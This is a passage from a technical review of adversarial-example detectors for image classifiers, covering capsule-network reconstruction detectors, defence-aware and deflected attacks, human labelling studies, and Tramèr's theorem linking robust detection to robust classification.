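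Most of the argument depends on that "if", because a network can misclassify a reconstruction like any other image. An attacker may be able to make the decoder produce a 4 that is just flawed enough for the network to classify it as a 3.

Combining detectors also doesn't by itself guarantee much more protection. In 2017, researchers evaded a combination of several detectors with only slightly more distortion than they needed to evade the strongest one alone.

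### The reconstruction-aware test

The 2019 detector used only the global threshold, so its attacker had to make the network output a wrong label while keeping the reconstruction error below θ. Qin and colleagues built a version of PGD that optimizes for both, with a weight that sets the balance between them. They tuned the weight for each network and dataset to make the attack as strong as they could. The table compares this attack with ordinary PGD on the capsule network, at a false positive rate of 5%. Each cell gives the success rate, then the undetected rate, as percentages.

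| Dataset | Targeted, ordinary | Targeted, reconstruction-aware | Untargeted, ordinary | Untargeted, reconstruction-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 86 / 0 | 50.7 / 33.7 | 99 / 0 | 88.1 / 37.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 55 / 10 | 53.7 / 29.8 | 87 / 51 | 84.9 / 75.5 |
| SVHN | 84 / 46 | 82.0 / 79.2 | 99 / 68 | 98.9 / 97.5 |

On MNIST, the detector had caught every successful attack, but it missed a third of all targeted attempts when the attacker knew about it. On SVHN it stopped working, missing about 97% of successful targeted attacks, slightly more than the 95% that would be missed by flagging 5% of images at random.

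In most of these tests, evading the detector did little to lower the attack's success rate. On Fashion-MNIST and SVHN the rate fell by about two points at most, and for targeted attacks on MNIST it rose from 95% to 98.6% against CNN+CR, one of the two CNNs. Qin and colleagues conclude that the attack can fool their detector only with a much lower success rate. That is true of targeted MNIST attacks against the capsule network, where the rate fell from 86% to 50.7%.

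The capsule network still did better than both CNNs on every dataset. For targeted attacks on Fashion-MNIST, its rate was 29.8%, compared with 88.4% for CNN+R, the network without a mask. On SVHN its lead is of little use, because its rate was still 79.2%, compared with 97.9% and 99.3% for the CNNs.

Reconstructing the image from one class seems to help against an informed attacker too, though not in every case. Qin and colleagues compared their masked capsule network with two variants under the reconstruction-aware attack on CIFAR-10. The variant whose decoder received all the capsules had the highest undetected rate. The other, DeepCaps, passes the winning capsule to the decoder as a single vector and did slightly worse than the masked network. With CNNs on MNIST, however, the mask barely helped against targeted attacks and worsened detection of untargeted ones.

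An attacker without the weights did far worse. On MNIST, black-box versions of the attack went undetected 1.0% of the time when targeted and 2.4% when untargeted, compared with 33.7% and 37.9% for white-box versions. For CNN+CR, the black-box rates were 11.0% and 24.9%. Knowing the detector's design still helped the attacker, because the detector had caught all of the ordinary black-box PGD attacks. On CIFAR-10, the undetected rate also dropped sharply without the weights.

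These low figures depend on the attacker using a single substitute network. MagNet also relied on secret weights, and this protection failed within a year.

### The three-detector model

Qin and colleagues' 2020 model added the local best and cycle-consistency detectors, so an attacker had to meet all the conditions above at once. On SVHN, an ordinary white-box attack succeeded 96.0% of the time. When the attack also tried to escape detection, its success rate fell to 69.0%.

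The fall of 27 points is good evidence that the aims conflict on SVHN, but weaker evidence that the system is safe. An attacker can run both attacks on the same picture and keep any image that fools the classifier and passes the detectors, so if one attack succeeds less often, the attacker loses only computing time. The undetected rate is still the better measure of safety.

On SVHN, the undetected rate of the defence-aware attack is at most 69.0%, compared with 79.2% for the 2019 network. But the 2020 test also allowed smaller changes to the image (16/255 instead of about 25/255), so part of the improvement comes from a more restricted attacker.

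On CIFAR-10 the two aims barely conflicted. The success rate was 49.3% for ordinary PGD and 46.8% for the defence-aware attack, which had an undetected rate of 28.9%.

### Later re-evaluations

Bryniarski and colleagues defeated four other published detectors, none based on reconstruction. At a 5% false positive rate, targeted attacks had succeeded at most 13% of the time in the original tests, but the new attacks succeeded between 83% and 100% of the time. In *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) attacked the 2019 capsule detector again and raised its undetected rate on Fashion-MNIST from 78.2% to 86.1%. They suspect that routing, the repeated step that sets how much each lower capsule contributes to each class, obscures the gradients that attacks follow.

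If they are right, the capsule network seemed stronger than it was partly because the attacks followed poor directions, which is the case where R is low and R* is not. The extra eight points also change the networks' ranking. CNN+CR had an undetected rate of 81.2% in the same test, so the capsule network did better than CNN+CR under the older attack and worse under the newer one.

The starting figure of 78.2% is close to the 75.5% that Qin and colleagues reported for untargeted attacks on Fashion-MNIST. The gap is wider on MNIST, where Qin's group reported 37.9%, while Gu and colleagues measured 57.8% before strengthening the attack and 67.1% afterwards. Gu and colleagues trained their own networks, so the difference may not be entirely due to the attack. They also warn that it is too early to call capsule networks more robust than CNNs, because further attacks may do better.

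The three-detector model's figures of 69.0% on SVHN and 28.9% on CIFAR-10 come from its designers, and nobody appears to have published an independent re-evaluation. Given the record of other defences, these figures are probably best treated as lower bounds on a determined attacker's success.

### Attacks that really change the picture

Qin and colleagues argue that many of the attacks that still go undetected are no longer adversarial. If an attacker can get past the detectors only by changing a 4 until people also read it as a 0, the network is right to call it a 0. They call this a deflected attack and present it as a way out of the cycle in which a new attack defeats each new defence.

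In 2018, before the three-detector model, Frosst and colleagues reported that an attack aimed at their reconstruction check could fool it, but typically only by making the image resemble the target class.

The 2019 paper added two kinds of evidence. The first is a random sample of SVHN images from successful, undetected attacks with 0 as the target. Many of the images made against the capsule network look like a 0, but few of those made against the two CNNs do, even though the attacker had the same limit on how much each pixel could change. However, the sample covers only one target, and the people judging the likeness knew what it was.

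The second comes from Fashion-MNIST, where Qin and colleagues measured how often the reconstruction-aware attack succeeded for every pair of original and target classes. With the capsule network, success varied greatly from pair to pair, much more than with the CNNs, and was highest between classes that look alike. We would expect this from a network that uses the same features as people, since turning a shirt into a T-shirt should be easier than turning a bag into a sweater.

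A simpler explanation is that the reconstruction check itself favours similar classes, because a picture of a shirt is already close to what the decoder produces for a T-shirt. But something about the capsule classifier must contribute too, because CNN+CR also rebuilds the image from the target class and its success rates didn't follow the same pattern.

### What people saw

For the 2020 paper, Qin and colleagues asked people to label the attacked images and collected five labels per image, which limits the effect of a careless answer. On SVHN, people gave the target label to 69.7% of the undetected black-box attacks on the capsule model, compared with 14.3% for a plain network. On CIFAR-10, the study found no reliable effect.

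This is much better evidence than a few printed examples. The participants only had to say what they saw, and the comparison with a plain network helps rule out the possibility that SVHN digits are so blurred that people would pick the target label anyway.

The reason the share became so high is less clear. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attacks produce an image that people read as the target. A weak defence that lets 350 attacks through, including these 50, has a deflected share of 14.3%. A stronger one that lets only 72 through, including the same 50, has a share of about 69%. The images are the same in both cases, and the share rises only because the stronger defence blocks more of the attacks that don't look like the target.

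The defender is better off under either explanation, but the two predict different results for a better attack. If the detectors force an attacker to redraw the digit, a better attack should also produce redrawn digits, whereas if they mainly filter out clumsy attacks, a better one may produce images that pass and still look like the original. Counting all the attack images that people read as the target digit, both before and after detection, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

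Gu and colleagues' stronger attack got more SVHN images past the 2019 detector than the older attack did (96.8% against 94.7%). They found no obvious visual difference between the images from the two attacks. The gain is small and the comparison was by eye, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that getting past the detector requires a more visible change.

### What deflection does to the undetected rate

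The undetected rate assumes that the original label y is still correct, which the limit ε is supposed to ensure. If people read the altered image as t, that assumption is false, and a detector that passes the image is "arguably behaving correctly", as Qin and colleagues put it.

The usual scoring is even worse in the opposite case, where an attack changes an image of a 4 until it looks like a 0 and the network still classifies it as a 4. The network is now wrong, but the scoring counts this as a failed attack and a success for the defence.

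With h for the share of undetected attacks that people read as the target class, a corrected rate would be

R_adv = R · (1 − h)

Suppose 400 of 1,000 attacks go undetected. With h = 69.7%, the correction removes about 279 of them from the count, and the undetected rate falls from 40% to about 12%. With h = 14.3%, the plain network's value, the rate falls only to about 34%. The correction can therefore change the rate more than most differences between detectors do.

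The study measured h on black-box attacks, however, so it would be a mistake to apply it to the white-box results. A small, precisely aimed change is likely to depend on the details of the substitute network, while a change that really makes a digit look like a 0 should work on almost any network that can read digits. Black-box attacks that get through are therefore probably deflected more often than white-box ones. On SVHN, the corrected rate for an attacker who has the weights is unknown.

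On CIFAR-10, there is no reliable sign that people read the images as the target class, so the 28.9% has to count in full as ordinary missed attacks.

The correction is also harder to apply in practice, because measuring h requires paying people to look at the attacked images, whereas anyone can compute R from them in minutes. Since h changes with the dataset, the attack and the size limit, a designer who reports a new undetected rate needs a new human study to measure h again.

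### Can a change of 16/255 redraw a digit?

A limit of 16/255 may be enough for this when a street number contrasts only slightly with its background, although turning black ink into white paper would take all 255 steps.

A stroke is visible because it differs in brightness from its surroundings, and the attacker can change both. If a painted digit is 30 levels darker than the wall behind it, the attacker can erase a stroke by lightening it by 15 levels and darkening the wall next to it by 15. The attacker can also add a stroke to a bare patch of wall by darkening the stroke's area by 15 levels and lightening the wall around it by 15, which gives it the same contrast as the original strokes. With a limit of 16/255 per pixel, the attacker can erase or create a difference of up to 32 levels this way.

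On a digit with a contrast of 150 levels, the same attacker can weaken an old stroke only to 118 levels and add a new one of 32. Most people would still read the original digit, perhaps with a smudge. So whether a change of 16/255 per pixel can turn one digit into another depends mainly on how faint the digit is, and also on how much of it has to change. For example, turning a 1 into a 0 takes much more change than turning a 3 into an 8, which takes two short strokes.

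Gu and colleagues saw both outcomes at an even lower limit of 12/255, where the largest difference is 24 levels. Some randomly chosen SVHN digits came to look like the target, a 0, to people, but others did not, including large digits and digits with thin strokes.

The same arithmetic gives different results on the other datasets. MNIST pixels are nearly all 0 or 1 and can't go beyond those values, so a limit of 0.3 lets an attacker fade the old ink to 0.7 and draw new strokes at 0.3. The old digit stays more than twice as dark as anything new, although a faint extra stroke can make a 4 look somewhat like a 9. On CIFAR-10, at 8/255, the largest difference is 16 levels, and a few strokes, however strong, won't turn a frog into a truck. That probably explains why the human study found no reliable effect there.

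The limit allows an attack to redraw some SVHN digits, but an attack on a plain network can usually produce its target label without changing the digit's shape, as the 14.3% suggests. The limit alone therefore can't explain the high share for the capsule model.

The perturbation limit still affects how good deflection looks. At a smaller limit, an attacker can redraw fewer digits, so fewer attacks should get through, but those that do are more likely to be adversarial in the original sense. At a larger limit, redrawn digits become common and h rises, even if the number of images that get through and are adversarial in the original sense stays the same or grows. A fair test would report R and h together at several limits, for example 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 on SVHN.

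### What a deflected attack still achieves

Deflection makes the attack visible. Anyone who looks at the picture can see a 0, and someone who remembers that the house is number 4 can tell that something is wrong. The attack has therefore failed if the attacker wanted a harmless-looking image to trigger a particular label.

The attack may have worked for other purposes. If the attacker wants an automatic system to record the wrong house number, a digit that everyone reads wrongly works at least as well as one that only the network misreads. Sending flagged images to human reviewers wouldn't help, because the detector passes the image, and a reviewer who did see it would agree with the classifier. This is ordinary forgery, and discovering it would require the original photograph or another record of the correct number.

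## Why detecting attacks is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly

Testing a detector against some attacks cannot rule out a stronger one. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves a theorem that offers another way to judge a detector's published results. Anyone with a detector that works against every perturbation up to size ε can use it to build a classifier that labels images correctly under every perturbation up to ε/2. This classifier would be far too slow to run, but its accuracy can be compared with that of existing classifiers.

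If a CIFAR-10 detector achieves 90% robust accuracy against perturbations of size 8/255, it implies a classifier that achieves 90% at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without outside data reached about 79% at 4/255. Either the detector is also a breakthrough in classification or, more likely, its evaluation used weak attacks.

### What counts as robust

A classifier's robust accuracy at ε is the share of images that it labels correctly under every perturbation up to ε. For a classifier with a detector, an image counts towards robust accuracy if both of these hold:

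- The system passes the clean image and labels it correctly.
- The system either flags or correctly labels every altered version within ε.

The first condition rules out a detector that flags everything. It also makes a false alarm on a clean image a failure, just like a missed attack. For the capsule network trained without the cycle-consistency loss, the cycle-consistency detector flags 33.46% of clean images, so robust accuracy with that detector could be at most 66.54%, even if the detector never missed an attack.

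### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr's classifier handles an input x̂, which may be an attacked image, as follows:

1. Run the system with the detector on x̂. If it passes x̂, output its label.
2. If it flags x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it passes, and output the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Now suppose x is a clean image of a 4 on which the detector is robust up to ε, and an attacker changes it by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. If the system passes x̂, the label must be "4", because x̂ is within ε of x. If the system flags x̂, the search is certain to find an image that passes, because x itself passes and lies within ε/2 of x̂.

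The search may come across a different image first, x′. The triangle inequality limits how far x′ can be from the clean image:

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector is robust on x up to ε, so if it passes x′, the label is again "4". With ε = 8/255, for example, an attacker might raise a pixel from 120 to 124 and the search might then raise it to 128, which is eight steps from the original and so still within ε.

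The new classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every image where the detector is robust at ε. It is also at least as accurate on clean images, since it copies the system's label whenever the system accepts the input.

Tramèr compares the theorem to error-correcting codes. Suppose a code has only two valid messages, 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two wrong digits, because it takes three to turn one valid message into the other. But the receiver can correct only one wrong digit, by choosing the nearest valid message, so 001 becomes 000. Clean images correspond to the valid messages, and the attacker's changes correspond to the errors.

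If a clean 4 and a clean 9 lie within ε of each other, no detector can be robust on both. It would have to accept the 9 and label it "9". But the same image is also an altered version of the 4, so the detector would have to either flag it or label it "4".

### From a classifier to a detector

The converse of the theorem also holds, so a classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a detector that is robust at ε. The detector runs the classifier on every image within ε/2 of the input, passes the input if all of them get the same label, and flags it otherwise.

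Suppose an attacked image x̂, at most ε from the clean image x, passed this test with a wrong label. Every image within ε/2 of x̂ would then have that wrong label, including the one halfway between x and x̂. But the halfway image is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is robust and gives the correct label, so this can't happen. (The proof needs a halfway image to exist, as it always does for the L1, L2 and L∞ distances.)

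Building a detector this way lowers accuracy on clean images, because the detector passes an image only if the classifier gives the same label to everything nearby. The detector's clean accuracy therefore equals the classifier's robust accuracy. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network that labels 86.40% of images correctly when they are clean and 68.15% under attack at 4/255. A detector built from it for 8/255 would label at most 68.15% of clean images correctly. It would flag at least 18.25% of clean images, more than three times the usual 5% false positive rate.

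Results for certified defences fit the factor of two well. Tramèr compares a certified CIFAR-10 classifier by H. Zhang and colleagues (2020) with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021). The classifier guarantees 39% robust accuracy against perturbations of size 4/255, and the detector guarantees 37% at 8/255. At twice those sizes, the figures are 33% and 32%.

### Turning published rates into a claim

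Few papers on detectors report robust accuracy in this sense. Tramèr therefore estimates it from the rates they do report:

robust error ≤ false positive rate + missed-attack rate + clean error

The sum is an upper limit on the true error because an image can fail in only three ways: the detector flags the clean version, the classifier mislabels the clean version, or an attack succeeds. The true error can be lower than the sum because one image may fail in several ways. Subtracting the sum from 100% gives the lowest robust accuracy that the published rates imply, provided that no stronger attack exists.

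For example, Raghuram and colleagues (2021) reported a CIFAR-10 detector that missed at most 19% of attacks with an L2 size of up to 4.0, at a false positive rate of at most 20%. The classifier mislabelled 5% of clean images. These three rates add up to 44%, so the results imply a robust accuracy of at least 56% at 4.0. They therefore also imply that a classifier exists with at least 56% robust accuracy against attacks of half that size, 2.0. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at 2.0.

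The same detector's MNIST results implied robust accuracy of at least 74% against perturbations of L2 size 8.9, which is more than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of another class. An attacker allowed perturbations that large could often replace a digit with a clean image of a different digit, and the detector would have no basis for flagging it.

### Fourteen detectors

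Tramèr applied this calculation to 14 published detectors. The table shows the eight results for CIFAR-10. The last column gives the robust accuracy of the best classifier at the time of Tramèr's survey, against perturbations up to half the detector's size limit.

| Detector's size limit | Implied robust accuracy, at least | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|
| L2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
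| L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| L∞, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| L∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| L∞, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |

Across CIFAR-10, MNIST and ImageNet, 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best one known. Tramèr describes these implied classifiers as far better, which is true of most but not all of them. One exceeds the best known classifier by seven percentage points, and another, on ImageNet, by only two (7% against 5%).

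None of the papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of them tested only fixed attacks that weren't adapted to the detector, then treated the results as if they applied to every attack. Later attacks completely broke several of these detectors. Readers could have become suspicious earlier by doing the calculation, which needs only three published numbers and no new attack.

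### Checking the capsule detectors

Tramèr's survey doesn't include the three-detector capsule model of Qin and colleagues, but their paper gives the figures needed for the calculation on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, the false positive rate was 5%, their defence-aware attack went undetected 28.9% of the time, and the network mislabelled 7.4% of clean images. These add up to 41.3%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 58.7%. Neither they nor Tramèr published this result, which is calculated here from their figures.

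The same figures also imply that robust accuracy is at most 71.1%, because at least 28.9% of images would fail even if all three kinds of failure occurred on the same images.

The whole range from 58.7% to 71.1% is below the 79% that classifiers had reached at 4/255 by 2021. The capsule model's results therefore don't imply an unknown kind of classifier, so the model passes the check.

These results are also less impressive when compared with plain classifiers than with rival detectors. A plain classifier is a system that never flags anything, so its robust accuracy at 8/255 can be compared directly, without the theorem. RobustBench lists a classifier from 2019, the year before the capsule paper, with 59.53% robust accuracy at the full 8/255, slightly above the capsule model's lower limit.

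### Why passing proves little

The noise-based statistical test that Qin and colleagues compared with their own detectors also passed the check, since 66% is well below 79% (the 8/255 row in the table). Yet a defence-aware attack of the same size went undetected 97.8% of the time, so the test's actual robust accuracy was at most about 3%. The check can expose implausibly high claims, but a lower claim can pass and still be false.

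The 28.9% comes only from targeted attacks, which weakens the claim made for the capsule model. Robust accuracy requires that no wrong label gets through, and an attacker who doesn't care which wrong label results can try all nine and keep whichever works.

In the 2019 tests on Fashion-MNIST, the capsule network's undetected rate was 29.8% for targeted attacks and 75.5% for untargeted ones. If the rate on CIFAR-10 also rose to 75.5% for untargeted attacks, the implied lower bound on robust accuracy would fall from 58.7% to 12.1%. Qin and colleagues report no untargeted results for the CIFAR-10 model, so its true robust accuracy could be far below 58.7%.

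### The records in 2025 and 2026

Classifiers have improved since Tramèr's survey, but the best public result has barely changed since 2024. In April 2026, the top-ranked network on RobustBench was still the one from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It correctly labels 93.68% of clean images and 73.71% of images attacked with perturbations of up to 8/255.

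*MeanSparse* (2024) added a step to this network that suppresses small variations in its features, which raised the score on the standard AutoAttack test to 75.28%. Bunzel still listed that version as the most robust in July 2026. But the step blocks the gradients that attacks follow. An attack that replaced them with approximate gradients lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's.

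In *DIGN* (November 2026), Ye, Wang and Zhou reported higher accuracy under attack, 76.11% on a version of AutoAttack for randomised defences. They add random noise to every input and train small extra modules inside an otherwise fixed network. Without the noise at test time, accuracy under attack falls to 37.38%, below the 46.99% of an ordinary hardened network with the same architecture.

The defence works partly because the gradients for different random draws point in almost unrelated directions, so an attacker has to average many of them. Ye and colleagues found that an earlier version lost accuracy as the attack averaged more samples, and that a smoothing filter largely prevented this for the numbers of samples they tried. An attacker who averages more samples might still do better, so 73.71% is the safer figure for comparison.

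The theorem requires accuracy at 4/255, which RobustBench doesn't list for CIFAR-10, but results from two other networks allow an estimate. Hou and Liu's network scored 45.09% at 8/255 and 68.15% at 4/255. A smaller one in *MeanSparse* scored 49.12% and 68.88%, with 84.59% on clean images. Halving the perturbation limit recovered about 56% of the accuracy lost to the attack for both networks. If the same holds for the record network, it would score about 85% at 4/255.

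The newer records don't change the result of the check for the capsule model, but they make its figures less impressive. The best plain classifier now scores higher at the full 8/255 than the capsule model's upper limit of 71.1%. It is also slightly more accurate on clean images (93.68% against 92.6%) and raises no false alarms, although its training used 300 million synthetic images.

The new records also don't make the suspicious claims in the survey credible. The detector with an implied 96% at 4/255 would still need a classifier more accurate under attack than the record network is on clean images. The claims of 81% at 20/255 and 80% at 26/255 would need classifiers that reach those figures at 10/255 and 13/255, but the best classifiers don't reach them even at 8/255.

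### Where the theorem stops

The implied classifier is slow because it has to search through the images within the perturbation limit. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, a limit of 4/255 lets each value take up to nine levels, which gives up to about 10 to the power of 2,931 images to try. The theorem therefore allows for a fast, reliable detector even if every fast classifier is fragile, but such a detector would imply a slow classifier that is much better than the fast ones.

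Tramèr doubts that more computing time would make classifiers much more robust. Adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images, and the errors appear on new images, which suggests that classifiers lack data rather than computing power. The slow classifier that a detector implies needs no more training data than the detector did, which is a good reason to be suspicious of claims of robust detection. But Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether a slow search could make classifiers much more robust.

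The proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Patch attacks, for instance, usually have a limit on the size of one connected patch. If one patch changes the top left corner of an image and another changes the bottom right, no single patch of twice the size covers both, so the step from ε/2 to ε fails. The theorem therefore can't be used to check Deng and colleagues' patch results. The same problem arises with fog or any other change that has no agreed distance.

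Even where a distance exists, a small change can alter what a picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues asked people to label AutoAttack images that had fooled their best network at 8/255. From this small study, they estimate that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original labels, so people would score only about 90%. Their projections of robust accuracy for larger networks and datasets level off at about the same figure. By the theorem, if a CIFAR-10 detector had a robust accuracy well above 90% at 16/255, there would be a classifier that beats people at 8/255, partly by giving pictures labels that people no longer agree with.
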